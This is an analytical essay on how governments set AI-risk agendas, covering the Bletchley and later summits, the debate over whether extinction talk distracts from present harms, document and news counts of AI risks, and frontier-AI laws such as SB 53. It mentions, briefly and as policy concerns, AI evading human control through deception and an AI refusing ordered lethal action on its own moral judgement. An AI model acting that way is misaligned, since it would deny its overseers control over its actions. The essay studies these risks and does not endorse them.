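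In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Gill (2023) considers several motives for the summit. Sunak had perhaps less than a year left in office, and leading the world on AI may have looked like his best chance of a legacy. It may also have been a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill thinks people should also believe Sunak when he says the subject matters, particularly as the summit was unlikely to win many votes. National prestige was also at stake. *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* (2023), from the Blavatnik School of Government, calls British leadership something of a coup for Sunak so soon after the Brexit crisis.

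Kingdon's model fits this history well, but that may be weak evidence for it, because almost any policy can be described afterwards as a problem, a proposal and a willing politician. The streams were also not very independent here, since the same few people were heavily involved in each. The heads of leading AI companies helped to raise the alarm, and their companies supplied the access on which the main proposal depended. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026).

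### What the summit covered

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an official introduction to the event, named two priorities. One was misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI in a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. The government said it did not wish to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that other processes, including those at the OECD and the Council of Europe, could deal with them better. The document does not mention military AI, either as a priority or as a matter for other forums.

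Published summaries of the first day's eight roundtables, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), also don't mention armies using AI. Participants discussed biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, elections, inequality and human rights. They concluded that current models made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers to do harm and posed no existential risk. China had accepted its invitation, and Jones's prediction came true.

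In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank describes how the guest list shaped the discussion. Every country at Bletchley was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, so they could expect to agree on biosecurity. Cybersecurity discussions in Washington are usually about China, but those at the summit covered only non-state actors. Frank thought it would have been incongruous to invite China in order to set rivalry aside and then start an argument between rivals.

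This is decent evidence for Bachrach and Baratz, but there is also an innocent explanation. Diplomats often get agreement by leaving out whatever would prevent it, and a separate series of summits on military AI had begun in The Hague that February. Discussing a subject at a different summit is not the same as suppressing it, although the choice of summit still matters when the prime minister attends only one of them.

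Critics at the time mostly complained about other omissions. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", though she welcomed what looked like a late shift towards nearer-term risks. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked in a speech at the American embassy whether a faulty algorithm that cost an old man his healthcare plan was not "existential for him". Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, told Computer Weekly that the focus on apocalyptic risks obscured the fact that British public bodies were already deploying AI and automated decision-making.

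In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) finds that the release of the new models created a sense of crisis, that people framed the danger as a threat to humanity, and that Britain changed its approach to governing AI in response. She treats the power to set the agenda on digital technology as a distinct form of power that could lessen or worsen the technology's effects. In an earlier essay, *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024), she argued that regulators should not sidestep messier, more mundane harms to shared social life.

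Policy attention had jumped, but there was still little binding action. Sunak was reluctant to regulate early, and nobody at Bletchley tried to agree on enforceable rules. Britain gained an AI Safety Institute, a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a promise of access to models, and a declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU.

### How it closed by 2025

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, kept the emphasis on safety, and participants agreed to build a network of safety institutes. The summit again left out military uses of AI. An article from Defense Priorities, an American think tank, called these "the elephant in the room", since reports about Israel's Lavender system were already public.

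The New Statesman describes a cabinet meeting in November 2024 at which Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential danger the year before, presented AI as a solution to Keir Starmer's ministers, who were struggling with budget cuts. In February 2025 the summit series reached Paris as the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the meeting of turning to boosterism. The New Delhi summit a year later took "impact" as its theme, according to Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026), and focused on who could benefit from AI.

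Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, suggests changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition as possible explanations for governments' loss of interest in AI safety. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream had become less favourable, although the problem had not become smaller, since the models kept improving. Her advice fits Kingdon's theory, as she recommends writing proposals now so that they are ready when an incident revives interest. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, likewise look at how a crisis could lead to global coordination.

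Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that safety advocates are partly to blame for the policy window closing. They tried to regulate dangers that did not yet exist, which made the costs immediate and the benefits distant. Advocates were drawn to the example of AI-assisted pathogens because it made the risk tangible for politicians, but some politicians came away thinking the risk was more urgent than the evidence justified. When studies then suggested that current models added little to this risk, the advocates lost credibility. Warning two years early can still harm advocates even if the evidence later moves towards them, as the safeguards that developers added in 2025 suggest it has.

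Leicht sees the safety institutes as the main success of the period, because they built expertise and made few enemies. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's argument that a burst of attention leaves behind organisations that keep working after politicians lose interest. Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias. Britain therefore kept staff and funding for work on the pathogen threat while ministers disliked the word "safety".

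### The distraction argument

Many critics of Bletchley believed that talk of extinction was taking attention away from harms that AI already causes. A *Nature* editorial made this case in June 2023. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) try to restate it as a proper argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies turn the conversation to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. Uuk works for a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and so has a stake in the answer, but the paper's reasoning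 is explicit enough to check.

They accept that investment soared. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion, nearly eight times its 2022 level. But ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm, and they found no evidence that the alarm attracted the investment. That seems right. This is also the least important of the four effects, because more investment in AI need not mean less attention to its harms.

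The claim about executives is stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow. They answer that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and that executives in other industries, such as tobacco, dominated policy discussions without talk of doom. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, so its dominance was real, at least in those hearings. Leach attributes this dominance to the industry's influence over how people understand technology, and she finds similar patterns in earlier debates about the internet and privacy. This supports Swoboda and colleagues' view that talk of existential risk did not cause it.

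Some critics suspect that AI companies steered the conversation toward future risks. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collects their reasons, among them that talk of existential risk lets companies appear to want regulation while they avoid rules for "lesser" technologies and questions about copyright and surveillance. That shows a motive but not that the tactic worked, and Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening politicians would be a risky way to avoid regulation. They also cite Google's chief executive, who called biased results from the company's image generator "unacceptable", as evidence that firms worry about present harms. This evidence is weak, because an executive who apologises for an embarrassing product may still lobby for rules that cover only future ones.

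Their best evidence comes from legislation. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content but vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. Two of Leach's six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes. These choices would be hard to explain if politicians had stopped caring about present harms.

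The remaining premise is that the four effects would amount to a distraction. Swoboda and colleagues deny that attention is always zero-sum, citing steady or growing interest in AI ethics in Google searches and continued funding for organisations that work on it. They concede some trade-offs. For instance, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which someone worried about a rogue superintelligence could consider useless.

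Steady or growing interest in present harms is weaker evidence against crowding out than it seems, because interest in all AI topics was growing. Suppose a legislature held 10 hearings a year on AI before ChatGPT, 8 of them on present harms, and 40 a year afterwards, 16 of them on present harms. Hearings on present harms would have doubled while their share fell from 80% to 40%, so each side could cite an accurate figure. Testing for crowding out requires an estimate of how many hearings on present harms there would have been without the talk of extinction. If there would have been 25, that talk displaced nine hearings, whereas if there would have been 16 anyway, it displaced none.

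"Present harms" also covers very different problems. Deepfakes embarrass politicians and frighten voters, so they would probably get attention regardless of what anyone said about extinction. Nearly all of Swoboda and colleagues' examples are domestic harms like this. A legislature could pass many laws on deepfakes without discussing targeting software.

### Three survey experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited them through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

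Hoes and Gilardi showed three groups of participants five headlines with opening lines. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks, and one about AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

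The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result if the headlines had no effect, after allowing for the 69 hypotheses tested across the three studies. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
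| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. If anything, most of those ratings rose slightly. People considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and the immediate harms more likely, whichever headlines they saw.

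One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one at random. A single result that failed to repeat is weak evidence, though reading about extinction could still have a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

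The experiments have more important limits. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. Rating scales also don't force a choice, so participants can give every risk a 9, while a minister with limited time has to prioritize. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank risks, which is closer to the minister's problem, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

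Policy attention to AI risks may not follow public opinion. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers and found, in preliminary results, that academics were leading the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. If so, voter demand was not the reason governments held a summit on catastrophic risk.

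### Crowding out inside institutions

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, rightly take Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, while leaving open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, but a committee has a fixed number of hearing days and a ministry has a fixed number of people who understand AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how members of the US Congress divide their limited time among hundreds of policy areas, campaigning and constituents.

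The critics' strongest argument is about how governments divide their attention, and it requires neither a deceived public nor a conspiracy of executives. The government assigned extinction and pathogens to the Bletchley summit, a two-day meeting of around 100 people chaired by the prime minister, and left bias and automation to slower processes that few voters have heard of. European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power, and the public interest* says that capability risks and pre-deployment testing "took up much of the oxygen" there and in related discussions. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that such talk draws effort away from enforcing existing laws, and AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that the schools of thought behind such talk receive "outsized resources". All of this could be true even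 if all of Hoes and Gilardi's participants stayed as worried about bias as before.

One good reply to the claim that one AI fear crowds out another is that an institution's capacity is fixed only in the short term, and fear can enlarge it. Britain, for example, set up a new institute to test AI models. If the government hired new staff for it with new money, work on discrimination didn't have to lose anyone, but if it moved staff from other work, that work lost people.

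The other reply comes from the Paris summit. If talk of catastrophe had been drawing attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention when politicians lost interest in catastrophe. Instead, politicians mostly talked more about growth and opportunity. One series of summits can't settle the question, and the change of governments makes the comparison harder, but it suggests that the main competitor for a minister's attention is often economic growth rather than another danger.

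The remedy for neglect of the targeting threat depends on whether scarcity or power explains it. If pathogens crowded targeting software out of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, organisers could fix this by giving pathogens less time. If governments left it out because China was coming, or because they wanted the software themselves, cutting the session on pathogens would not have put it on the agenda. Jones's prediction and Frank's account of the guest list both favour the second explanation, and neither the survey experiments nor the laws on deepfakes bear on it.

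Better data could separate the two. Researchers would need to count hearings, as was done for oil and gas, across all of a legislature's committees for several years before and after 2022, and record which AI threat each hearing dealt with. They could then compare committees that heard a lot about extinction with similar ones that did not. The extinction statement of May 2023 would be a better dividing line than ChatGPT's release six months earlier, because the release raised interest in every AI risk at once, while the statement drew attention to one kind. Finer coding of Leach's hearings would not settle the question for targeting, because they were held by a subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and the armed services committees oversee the armed forces.

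Budgets and staff lists would be even more revealing, because they would show whether the people who test models for dangerous biological capabilities came from outside government or from a team that used to check algorithms for discrimination. They would also show whether any defence ministry moved money away from reviewing its own targeting systems after 2023. If those reviews had hardly any staff to begin with, concern about pathogens could have crowded out very little.

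## Counts of which AI risks appear in policy documents and the news

Critics who think AI-made pathogens get too much attention mostly point to summits, speeches and company safety tests. If the threat dominated policymaking, it should also appear often in ordinary government documents, such as bills, executive orders and agency guidance. Researchers have counted the risks mentioned in several collections of such documents, and the results support the critics less than they might expect. The same counts provide very little information about the targeting threat.

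### How the federal count works

The largest count, in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), covers 684 US federal documents. They come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) maintains. Each document's last major step, such as proposal or enactment, came between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

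The study builds on a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score each document on 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. For each risk, the model gave one of three scores:

- 1 if the document did not mention the risk
- 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures
- 3 if it clearly described measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more

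Hung and colleagues call a score of 3 "good coverage". They define breadth as the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk at all, and depth as the share of those documents that give it good coverage. For example, 64 documents briefly mentioned the category "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", and another 48 gave it good coverage.

Breadth = (64 + 48) ÷ 684 = 112 ÷ 684 = 16.4%

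Depth = 48 ÷ 112 = 42.9%

The table gives the figures for half of the 24 risks.

| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 40.1% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 27.2% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 251 | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 26.1% |
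| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 38.5% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 32.5% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 42.9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 42.5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 26.3% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 4.8% |

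Federal officials and legislators write most often about AI systems that someone could hack or that might not work reliably. The weapons category, which includes cyberattacks, ranks tenth of the 24 by breadth but third by depth, so a federal document that mentions these risks is more likely to set out what someone should do about them than it is for most other risks. This modestly supports the critics, although discrimination has almost the same depth.

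The breadth figures also limit how many documents could cover the pathogen threat. Even if all 112 documents in the weapons category were about biological weapons, they would make up only about one in six federal AI documents. Some documents about pathogens may instead be in the "dangerous capabilities" category, which covers what AI systems can do, including weapons development, deception and cyber-offence. Hung and colleagues don't report how many documents fall into both categories. The combined total could be anywhere from 123 documents, if one category contains the other, to 235 (34.4%), if they don't overlap. Since both categories include a lot besides biology, the number of documents about pathogens must be well below 235.

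The pathogen threat does not dominate federal AI policy when measured by number of documents. That may be the wrong measure, because it gives a minor bill the same weight as a major executive order. A threat that appeared in only 30 documents could still dominate policy if those were the 30 most important.

### What the merged categories hide

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that researchers collected from published lists. Its weapons category combines cyber weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so bills about AI-designed viruses, malware and armed drones would all count toward the same total. The published figures don't break down the 112 documents by type of weapon.

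The surveillance category is even less useful here. It combines malicious surveillance with disinformation, censorship and propaganda, and its definition refers to the aim of manipulating politics, public opinion and behaviour. An army that collects phone records to find enemy fighters has a different aim. A document about the danger of targeting software could be in this category, under weapons, privacy, robustness (because the software may misread a pattern) or overreliance (because an officer may trust it too much), or in none of them. The data therefore give an upper limit for attention to the pathogen threat but not for attention to the targeting threat.

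### Military AI as a tool and as a danger

Of the sectors scored, national security appears in the most documents, 415 of 684 (60.7%), and 282 of those give it good coverage. Someone who saw only these numbers might conclude that the military side of AI gets the most attention.

But a document can cover the sector without treating military AI as a risk. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* looks at 147 AI provisions that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. All but 36 came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the yearly laws that set defence policy and spending levels. The most common use of AI in the provisions was "military and public safety", which includes intelligence, weapons and disaster response. Two of the provisions count as attention to military AI but aren't about harm to civilians. One ordered a trial of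 AI for planning aerial refuelling, and the other asked for a draft policy on AI tools that intelligence staff could use without writing code.

In the second part of its analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory reports that fewer of the 147 provisions mentioned risks or harms than supported AI through measures such as grants, meetings and new institutions. Its risk labels can also be misleading, since "safety" covers both a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks and efforts to make military systems work autonomously when GPS is unavailable. One provision on rights violations is about investigating Chinese AI companies that support detention camps in Xinjiang. This fits the idea that states find it easier to accuse a rival than themselves, but it is only one example, and other provisions deal with the appropriate use of American autonomous weapons and with human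 oversight.

Recoding the documents would allow a proper comparison, and 684 is few enough to code by hand. Coders would record biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, targeting software and military surveillance separately. They would also record whether each document treats the technology as a danger or as something to acquire, and whose use of it causes concern. Two people should code every document independently so that readers could see how often they disagreed. AGORA's labels would help them find the military documents, but the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* warns that the labels depend on annotators' judgement and may be inconsistent.

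Suppose the coders found 40 federal documents about the danger of AI-made pathogens and 4 about the danger that American targeting software poses to civilians. The critics would be right that federal documents are imbalanced, but they would still need evidence about harm to show that the imbalance was a mistake. If the coders found 15 of each, the critics would be wrong about federal documents and would have to base their complaint on company tests and summits.

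### Errors and omissions in the federal count

The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that the language model it used to classify documents sometimes marked them as covering risks they didn't cover. The true count for the weapons category may therefore be lower than 112, which strengthens the case that pathogens don't dominate. Before the full run, the MIT team compared several models with human reviewers on only six documents.

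The result for "governance failure" is particularly doubtful. In an earlier run on more than 950 documents, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* ranked it as the most covered risk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which presents an older version of the results, warned readers not to rely on that finding because the model had misapplied the term. Under the scoring rules that Hung and colleagues print, the model should count only documents that describe how governance might fail. That may have solved the problem, but the category still came second.

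The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of the fraud and weapons categories. This is probably just a slip in preparing the table, but if the model received the swapped definitions, the weapons count would be 160 instead of 112. Weapons and dangerous capabilities together could then cover at most 283 documents, still fewer than the 332 on system security.

A bigger problem is that AGORA treats each AI-related section of a long law as a separate document, so a single defence act can add dozens to the total. Congress passed five of these acts in the period the Emerging Technology Observatory examined, and they supplied 111 provisions, about 22 each. This raises the count for national security compared with subjects that Congress handles in short, separate laws.

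Proposals also count the same as enacted laws, even when their sponsors don't expect them to pass. The count therefore measures policy attention, not binding action. A brief mention may not show much attention either, since a bill's introduction can list a dozen dangers that the rest of the text doesn't address. Of the 332 documents that mention system security, 259 do so only briefly.

Two omissions from AGORA probably lower the count for the targeting threat more than the count for the pathogen threat. AGORA contains no classified documents, and a government is likely to keep many of its rules for targeting software secret. It also leaves out most general law that doesn't mention AI. This lowers both counts, because it excludes the laws of war and general law on biological weapons.

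Hung and colleagues compare their counts with experts' ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. They find the widest gap in finance and insurance, but note that existing financial regulation may already cover some of the risk. Limited coverage of a threat in AGORA may likewise reflect existing regulation rather than neglect.

### State committees

A smaller study, *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), applied the same 24 categories to US state governments. The researchers searched all 50 states for official AI committees and found them in 31. Eighteen had published reports of 5 to 100 pages. The researchers coded the risks in these reports by hand and compared them with the 65 research publications that the repository drew on at the time.

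| Risk | Federal documents | State reports | Research publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 48.5% | 16% | 37% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 19.0% | 50% | 51% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16.4% | 16% | 57% |
| Unfair discrimination | 12.7% | 61% | 63% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 5.6% | 0% | 48% |
| Power centralisation | 3.1% | 16% | 41% |

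Comparing the order of risks within each column is safer than comparing percentages across columns, because the documents differ in scope. A federal "document" may be one section of a law, while a state report can discuss many risks, and the research publications are meant to list risks. There are also only 18 state reports, so one report changes a state percentage by more than five points.

The ranking of risks differs a lot between sources. Federal documents mention the weapons category more often than discrimination. Eleven state reports discuss discrimination, while only 3 discuss cyberattacks or weapons. (Migineishvili and colleagues give 13% for weapons in one place and 16% in another, but only the higher figure fits a whole number of reports.) None of the state reports discusses AI pursuing its own goals, although nearly half of the research publications do.

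This probably reflects what states are responsible for. They run schools, benefits and police forces, but they don't decide how the country fights wars. Economic growth was a motive for 11 of the committees, and better government services for 10. Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the reports discussed AI's benefits more fully than its risks. A state committee may leave out military targeting because it considers the subject outside its responsibilities, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect. But it does show that federal priorities are not the same as American priorities in general.

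### African governments

Neither of the two threats seems to dominate the policy agenda in Africa. For *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries and the Union. They rated each source by hand instead of counting risks.

All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on economic development, but their attention to safety varied. Iluobe and Selvan rated it high in Nigeria and Morocco, medium or medium-high in six cases, and low in the remaining six, including Egypt and Senegal. When governments discussed risks, they mostly wrote about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. They paid little attention to concentration of power or dangers from increasingly capable frontier systems.

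Iluobe and Selvan think the idea that poorer countries treat AI safety as a luxury explains only part of the pattern. Some of the harms, including the misuse of surveillance, are already happening, so dealing with them can't wait until countries are richer. They also suspect that large technology companies influence governments' priorities. Finally, they suggest that disinformation and privacy violations have identifiable victims and fit rules that officials already know how to write.

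The same government can also sound different in different settings. Ethiopia's strategy received a medium-high rating for safety, but its speeches and press releases received a low one. Nigeria's strategy was rated high, and its speeches and press releases medium. Someone who read only the speeches would therefore think both governments less concerned about safety than someone who read only the strategies. The sample is small and the ratings depend on two people's judgement, so these differences are suggestive at best. The study also doesn't rate biological weapons or military targeting separately, so it can't show how much African officials worry about either.

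### News coverage

News stories can influence what voters and officials regard as a problem. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in Australia, Britain, India, Israel, South Africa and the United States. They managed to download 31,252 articles. GPT-4o, a language model, identified 12,385 that reported harmful effects of AI and sorted them into the repository's seven broad groups of risk.

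The table shows the share of each country's articles that covered the two groups most common overall.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious actors and misuse |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Countries seem to differ, and for six of the seven groups the differences were too large to attribute to chance. Misuse was the leading subject in Britain, Australia, India and Israel, while South African and American outlets wrote more about inequality, jobs and the environment. The sample excludes paywalled and non-English articles, and the language restriction matters a great deal in India and South Africa.

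"Malicious actors and misuse" is an even broader category than those in the federal count, covering fraud, disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons. It has no separate figure for AI targeting, so it doesn't show how much Israeli coverage dealt with that threat, although Israel used AI to propose targets in Gaza during the last year of the sample. Israel's share for the whole category is almost the same as India's.

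A broad category can hide different concerns, as the American results show. Allaham and colleagues sorted American outlets by political leaning and found that misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% from left-wing ones. The right-wing articles included complaints that the government would use AI to suppress conservative opinions, while left-wing articles warned that AI could spread extremist content. The higher figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that right-wing outlets were more concerned about terrorists and hackers. Very few articles in the left-wing outlets mentioned AI advising terrorist groups on biological weapons. Allaham and colleagues don't give a comparable figure for the other outlets, so this only suggests that the pathogen threat gets less attention in the press than at summits.

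### Legislative hearings

Hearings would be a useful check on the document counts, but nobody seems to have published a count of them by AI threat. Leach sorts the testimony from her six Senate hearings by three beliefs that speakers shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies should lead it. These categories explain how people argued for light regulation, but they don't rank the dangers. Industry's share of the speakers is also unclear. Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants in one passage but gives a total of 21 witnesses in another, so the share could be anywhere from about 48% to 63%.

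Researchers could count which AI risks come up in Congress by building a full list of hearings from trackers and reading the transcripts. One such tracker, the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), lists four AI hearings in Congress in one week of September 2025, including one on whether federal law should override state rules on AI.

To distinguish different concerns about the same subject, counts of AI risks would have to record what each speaker feared. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, reported on a House subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power held in April 2026. Representative Yassamin Ansari raised concerns about the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it judged the action immoral. A count by subject alone would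 record both as concerns about military AI.

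## Which threats laws and company safety policies name or exempt

The few texts that govern frontier developers directly mostly name the same dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control. None expressly requires a developer to test for or report on the risk that an army could use its model to choose targets.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Dangers that trigger its rules | Computing threshold (operations) |
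|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Rescinded in January 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
| EU code of practice (2025) | In use, as a voluntary way to comply with a binding law | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | 10^25, set by the EU AI Act |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | In force since January 2026 | CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evading control | 10^26 |
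| New York's RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same as SB 53 | 10^26 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In force, but voluntary for developers | Advanced cyber capabilities | None, uses a classified benchmark |

### The 2023 order and its two thresholds

President Biden's October 2023 order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

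Until officials agreed on a technical definition, the order relied on computing power. Companies had to report a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second, which gives a sense of the gap. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the two thresholds in:

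10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

10^23 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes

Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum, so both would take longer. The lower threshold would still cover a biological model that a modest laboratory could afford to train.

Biology received other special treatment. CSIS noted at the time that this sprawling order was specific about only a few issues, including biosecurity. Until the government published testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests of whether a model helped non-state actors obtain biological weapons. They also had to report the results of tests on finding software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. Chemical weapons were not on that interim list.

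The 2023 executive order would have required a report on a model trained on DNA with 10^24 operations. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, and the state laws that followed did not copy its lower threshold for biological models. The laws in California and New York cover only models that are designed for general use and trained with at least a hundred times as many operations as that DNA model. Both laws name biological weapons, but they leave out the specialised biological tools that some biosecurity analysts worry about most.

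### California and New York

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk" whenever they release a new frontier model. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

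- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by the California State Assembly lists this among several exemptions that legislators added by amendment.

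Removing this exemption would do little to bring military targeting under the law. Suppose US forces use a frontier model to help choose targets, and an officer approves a strike that kills 60 civilians. The exemption applies only if the strike was lawful. Even without the exemption, the case would have to fit one of the law's three categories. The weapons category covers only CBRN weapons, and the crime category requires a lack of meaningful human oversight, which the officer's approval provided. A foreign army's strike would fall outside the law for the same reasons, even though the exemption doesn't cover foreign armies.

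Because the harm must come from a single incident, a campaign that killed 600 people, ten at a time, would not reach the minimum of 50, even if the same software had proposed every target. The definition fits a catastrophe like the release of a pathogen much better than a long series of small mistakes. The law does not exclude every military danger, since an autonomous weapon that ran on a frontier model and unlawfully killed a crowd could meet the definition.

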